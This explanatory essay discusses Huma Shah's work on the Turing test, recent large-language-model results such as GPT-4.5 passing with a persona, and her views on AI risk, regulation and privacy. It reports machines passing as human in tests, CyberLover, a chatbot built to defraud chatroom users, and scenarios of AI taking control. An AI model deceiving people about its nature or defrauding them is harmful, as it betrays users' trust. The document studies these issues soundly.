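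### GPT-4.5 and the 50 per cent criterion

The case that a machine has passed is now much stronger. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested large language models, which learn to produce language from huge amounts of text. The judges were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. The test was again a five-minute simultaneous comparison, but these judges had to choose which party was human.

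| | Royal Society, 2014 | Jones and Bergen, five-minute tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the top machine | 30 | 254 |
| Judge's options | Human, machine or unsure, for each party | Choose which party is human |
| Hidden human's task | Be themselves | Convince the judge that they are human |
| Criterion for a pass | Judges fail to identify the machine more than 30% of the time | Judges do no better than chance (50%) |
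| Top machine's score | Eugene: 33%, or 20% without unsure scores | GPT-4.5 with a persona: 73% |

Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person nearly three times out of four. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same persona, won 56 per cent of its tests. To check that the judges were paying attention, Jones and Bergen also included a version of the 1960s chatbot Eliza, which won 23 per cent.

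Eliza's score shows how low the 2014 threshold was. Eliza won 27 per cent of its tests with judges recruited online, just short of Turing's figure. Eugene's estimated 22 per cent under a forced choice is about the same as Eliza's overall score. The comparison is rough, because people's expectations of machines have changed since 2014. Some judges chose Eliza as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

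Shanahan's complaint about Eugene's character applies to GPT-4.5 as well. Jones and Bergen told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When they told it only to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background information, it won 36 per cent of its tests, enough to pass by the 2014 criterion but not by theirs. Jones and Bergen argued that a persona could not explain the whole result, since the machine still had to seem more human than the person it was tested against. That is a good answer, although they accepted that the humans might have done as well if they had played the same role.

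The researchers also addressed the objection about time by running a further experiment with 15-minute conversations. Judges chose the newer GPT-5 over the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent, while Eliza fell to 17 per cent. The researchers did not recruit experts as judges, so the results do not show whether a specialist could reliably identify these models.

### Machines built to pass

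Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argued that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Turing wanted a machine to learn from experience and pick up human fallibility in the process. In a 1951 lecture, he said that arranging a machine's education so that it automatically took on a form its makers had planned would be "a gross form of cheating", nearly as bad as hiding a person in the machine.

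On this view, Eugene should never have been eligible, whatever its score, because its developers had written its personality and evasive answers with judges in mind. Gonçalves counted such contest chatbots as descendants of Eliza rather than of Turing's learning machine. He accepted that large language models can now pass the Turing test.

The rule is harder to find in Turing's 1950 paper, where he imagined a machine programmed to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator, a trick much like Eugene's. It is also unclear whether GPT-4.5 would satisfy the rule. It learned its language from text, as Gonçalves's argument requires, but Jones and Bergen chose its persona after testing five prompts to see which worked best.

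## What does she say about machine deception and the risks of AI?

Shah's experiments measured how often machines fooled people, but she thinks the Turing test requires more than that. In an October 2016 interview about *Turing's Imitation Game*, she said the test's purpose is to find out whether a machine could answer whatever a judge asks "in a satisfactory and sustained manner". She denied that it tests for human-like intelligence.

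### Satisfactory and sustained answers

Her wording comes from the sonnet passage in Turing's 1950 paper, where he imagined a machine explaining its choice of words to an examiner. If its answers were "satisfactory and sustained", he thought, even a sceptic would not call the machine "an easy contrivance".

In *Why Non-Biological Intelligence ≠ Artificial*, a 2018 talk at a Coventry open day, Shah defined intelligence as "appropriately applying skills, knowledge and experience from learning to tasks ahead". She said machines were "not there yet", but in her view a machine that could give satisfactory and sustained answers to any question would have real intelligence, even though it was not biological.

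A machine can fool a judge without meeting this standard, as Eugene Goostman did at the Royal Society by dodging questions. A human can also fall short of it. In an example from Shah's slides, a judge asked a hidden man to name three items of clothing, and he replied "Frank, James and Betty". The joke did not persuade the judge that he was human, and a machine that listed three garments would have given a better answer. The mark out of 100 that judges gave each machine at Reading in 2008 therefore comes closer than the deception rate to measuring what Shah says the test is for.

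Warwick and Shah had made a more modest claim for the test in their 2015 paper *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, calling it a simple measure of how well a machine communicates. They wrote that Turing never described it as an indication of intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Shah's statement the following year that it "aims to investigate the intellectual capacity of machines". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines the Turing test as a test of human-level intelligence, the view Warwick and Shah rejected.

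Journalists still ask Shah about the subject. The *Financial Times* interviewed her in November 2022 for a column about a "Machiavellian machine", and Wells (2023) interviewed her a year later for *Is the Turing test dead?* in IEEE Spectrum. In June 2024 she commented on a viral video in which four AI models, playing historical figures on a train, worked out which passenger was human. In *'Reverse Turing test' asks AI agents to spot a human imposter*, she told Live Science that there is no agreed definition of intelligence, and asked which skill people want to test in which machine. A robot looking after an elderly person in Japan needs emotional skills and cultural knowledge that a driverless car in Phoenix does not.

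She made a similar point that year about *What Should Replace the Turing Test?* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2023). The paper proposes giving a program a reasoning problem, asking it to explain its answer, and then examining its source code for parts that work like human reasoning. Shah told Communications of the ACM, in *Beyond Turing*, that the Turing test already "allows for that kind of logical questioning". The test does allow the first two steps, but a judge cannot look at the code.

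Shah also asked how anyone could build artificial general intelligence without agreeing on what intelligence is. In the same article, François Chollet, then at Google, defined intelligence as the ability to efficiently learn new skills for tasks unlike any the system has encountered before. He found the Turing test of little use because it has no exact goal and is "about deceiving people".

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

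Shah had defended the Turing test against another rival, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2016. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed this set of puzzles, in which a program must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example: "John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln because he was defenseless. Who was defenseless?" Replacing "defenseless" with "vengeful" changes the answer from Lincoln to Booth. The two versions are almost identical, so a program that only looks for familiar keywords has few clues to the answer.

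In a blog post of 22 November 2016, Shah argued that this was no advance because judges already ask such questions. Her example was the question about the colour of a judge's red car, which Eugene had answered correctly at Reading. She found the challenge condescending because it implied that judges could not think of smart questions themselves. She wrote that the field needed an award of several million pounds for building a machine that could really converse.

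Her example is poor because Eugene only had to repeat the colour from the previous sentence, which takes memory but no common sense. Luciano Floridi's question about hanging a painting with a pair of shoes and a toothbrush would have been better, because it doesn't contain its own answer. According to the encyclopedia, Turing's test disallows tricky questions like the one about Lincoln, but Shah's judges could ask anything as long as they were polite.

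Even if the judges in a Turing test ask good questions, they ask different ones. Each judge gives a verdict on a whole conversation, and that verdict may depend on a joke or a spelling mistake. The Winograd challenge gives every program the same puzzles, each with a correct answer, so researchers can compare programs and see where they fail. Scientific American (2017) recommended it for distinguishing comprehension from simulated comprehension.

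Shah had better grounds for thinking that conversation is harder for a machine than working out what a pronoun refers to. By 2019, language models were solving about nine in ten of the standard Winograd puzzles, but it took several more years for one to beat real people in a three-party Turing test.

### CyberLover and online fraud

Shah trusted judges to ask good questions, but she thought people were easy to deceive. In her thesis, she gave the example of CyberLover, a program designed to steal the identities of people in chatrooms and defraud them. She argued that staging Turing's two tests could help people understand natural dialogue and reduce the risk from cybercrime.

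Her experiments recorded how often judges and readers misidentified a hidden party, but did not test whether taking part made anyone harder to defraud. The judges also knew that they might be talking to a machine. Chatroom users get no such warning, so CyberLover could fool a far higher proportion of people than the thesis's deception rate suggests. On the other hand, chatroom users have more than five minutes to become suspicious.

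Practice may not help. In *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*, Shah and Warwick cited research in which experienced police investigators were no better than the public at detecting deception, but were more inclined to think statements were deceptive. A judge who learned only to be suspicious would catch more machines but also mistake more humans for machines. Reading other people's conversations may not help much either. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024), people who read transcripts did worse than chance at telling AI from humans.

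None of these people had first studied how chatbots talk, so Shah could still be right. To test her claim properly, researchers would train one group on her transcripts and compare how well that group and an untrained one resisted a staged scam. In 2016 she and Warwick were studying a related question, whether judges of a particular sex or age were easier to deceive. They had data from 426 tests and more than 80 judges.

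Spotting lies would not be enough to identify a machine, because humans lie too. In *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, Warwick and Shah quoted a hidden human at Bletchley Park who claimed to be the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. The judge correctly decided that this was a human. Warwick was also a hidden human that day, but none of the six judges who questioned him recognised him as human. He had talked to one of them about the sitcom *The Good Life*, which the judge did not seem to know.

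Programs that can pass as human have become much more capable since Shah wrote about CyberLover. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier version of their GPT-4.5 study, Jones and Bergen (2025) warned that such models could spread misinformation or trick people into giving away information.

### "The End of Humanity"

In their 2015 paper, Warwick and Shah wanted to refute an argument they had assembled from two other people's claims. Murray Shanahan claimed that passing the Turing test means reaching human-level AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed that human-level AI leads to the singularity, when machines design ever more powerful machines and humans lose control of events.

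Warwick and Shah reasoned that if both claims were true, Eugene's success in 2014 would have doomed humanity. Humanity had survived, so at least one claim had to be false. They rejected Shanahan's and chose not to dispute Kurzweil's.

Their best argument is that a program could pass the Turing test by staying silent in every test. In one of the Royal Society tests, Cleverbot sent no replies, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge typed six messages, including "silence is golden", and marked it "unsure", which counted as a point for the machine under Warwick and Shah's rules. An unplugged computer could pass the same way, though nobody would credit it with human-like intelligence.

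The example shows that a machine can pass under these rules without being intelligent, but it also gives critics a reason to reject the rules. One of Cleverbot's two points in 2014 came from this breakdown. A silent machine would also fail by the standard Shah gave in 2016, since it gives no satisfactory answers.

The paper's main weakness is that Shanahan never accepted that Eugene had passed. He said that Turing would have wanted much longer conversations before crediting a machine with human-level AI. He could therefore agree with Kurzweil without concluding that humanity was doomed in June 2014. Warwick and Shah ridiculed the idea that length could matter so much, because it would mean that humanity was doomed once a machine could last for some particular time between five and ten minutes. But a longer conversation can matter without causing the danger, because it gives the judge more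 evidence of what the machine can do.

Warwick and Shah's conclusion is narrower than their paper's title may suggest. They argued that passing the Turing test is not a sign of approaching disaster. Even if they are right, advanced AI could still be dangerous for other reasons.

### The "mercantile human"

In her essay *Humane Humanoids vs. Mercantile Homo Sapiens*, posted in March 2017, Shah argued that intelligent machines are not the greatest existential risk to humanity: "The mercantile human is and has been throughout history." She meant people who put trade and their own group's advantage ahead of kindness. She pointed to empires that grew rich on slavery, Leonardo da Vinci's designs for weapons, and the television series *Westworld*, in which wealthy visitors torment humanlike robots for pleasure.

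She accepted that anxiety about malicious machines was valid, but she expected AI to make roads safer, help doctors diagnose illness sooner, and look after elderly people. She thought teams from several disciplines could prevent machines from taking control if they followed guidelines and learned from the machines' mistakes.

Her examples show that people can be greedy and cruel, but slavery and Renaissance warfare did not threaten to wipe out the species. Stephen Hawking, in a warning that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has quoted, feared an AI that would redesign itself faster and faster until humans, who evolve slowly, could no longer compete. That history has no precedent for this, so the conduct of merchants and emperors is very weak evidence of how likely it is.

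The essay's two halves are also hard to reconcile. If people have put trade before benevolence for centuries, it is not obvious why the companies that build AI would now put cooperation and guidelines first. Commercial rivalry might lead them to build dangerous machines, in which case the mercantile human and the intelligent machine would be parts of the same risk. Turing was less hopeful than Shah. She took the phrase "take control" from a 1951 talk in which he said people should expect machines to do so at some stage.

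### Robots, regulation and privacy

The guidelines that Shah cited in the essay came from RoboLaw, the project she joined after her doctorate. *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (2014) covers driverless cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots separately, since each raises different legal problems. Shah and Warwick were two of its 19 authors, so it can't be taken as a statement of her personal views. By her account, the 2014 Turing tests at the Royal Society were also part of an event to publicise RoboLaw. She and Warwick later submitted written evidence, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), to a House of Lords committee.

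In the 2017 essay, Shah looked forward to "all-seeing machines" that would monitor people to protect their privacy. She later worked on CSI-COP, which ran from January 2020 to June 2023 and asked members of the public to investigate how websites and phone apps tracked people by default, and whether this tracking complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to Coventry University, Shah directed the project's science and innovation, and its nine partners won a prize for the best innovative privacy project in December 2022. The project also produced a classification of cookies and other online trackers.

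Volunteers can examine far more websites than a small research team. But it is easier for them to record that a tracker is present than to decide whether it is legal, because legality may depend on what the user agreed to and why the company wants the data. Their results can show how common illegal tracking is only if they check a representative sample of sites.

Some of the project's published research is about its volunteers and the project itself. In 2023 Shah co-wrote a paper in PLOS ONE that used a survey of participants to study what makes people engage with citizen science. In May 2025 she and five colleagues published *Force majeure impact on citizen science*, about how events beyond a project's control affect such research. CSI-COP had begun only weeks before Covid-19 spread across Europe.

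### Gender in conversation and robots

Shah's research on gender grew out of the mistakes that judges at Reading made about people's sex. In one conversation printed in Shah and Warwick's 2016 paper, a hidden man chatted about local cafés and complained that nobody had given him free coffee. The judge thought he was a woman, and Shah and Warwick suggested this was possibly because he was talkative. The *Times* journalist who took Eugene for a human thought the supposed Ukrainian boy was a woman.

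Shah and Warwick asked whether designers should make virtual assistants gender-neutral. Users had typed abuse at the chatbot Jabberwacky, and a neutral character might attract less of it. But giving an assistant a gender might help it engage students or win customers' trust. They did not choose between these options, and called for more research on what would suit a robot carer.

In a February 2020 talk, Shah also asked whether AI teams that lack diversity risk building bias into their products. She returned to gender in *Not Born of Woman*, her chapter with Fred Roberts.

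The Reading conversations cannot show whether stereotypes caused the judges' mistakes, because they differ from one another in many ways. In one study that Shah and Warwick cited, researchers avoided this problem by giving people the same story with different names for the main character, and found that the name changed how people judged him. Researchers could do the same with a Turing test transcript by changing only the speaker's degree subject and asking readers whether they thought the speaker was a man or a woman.
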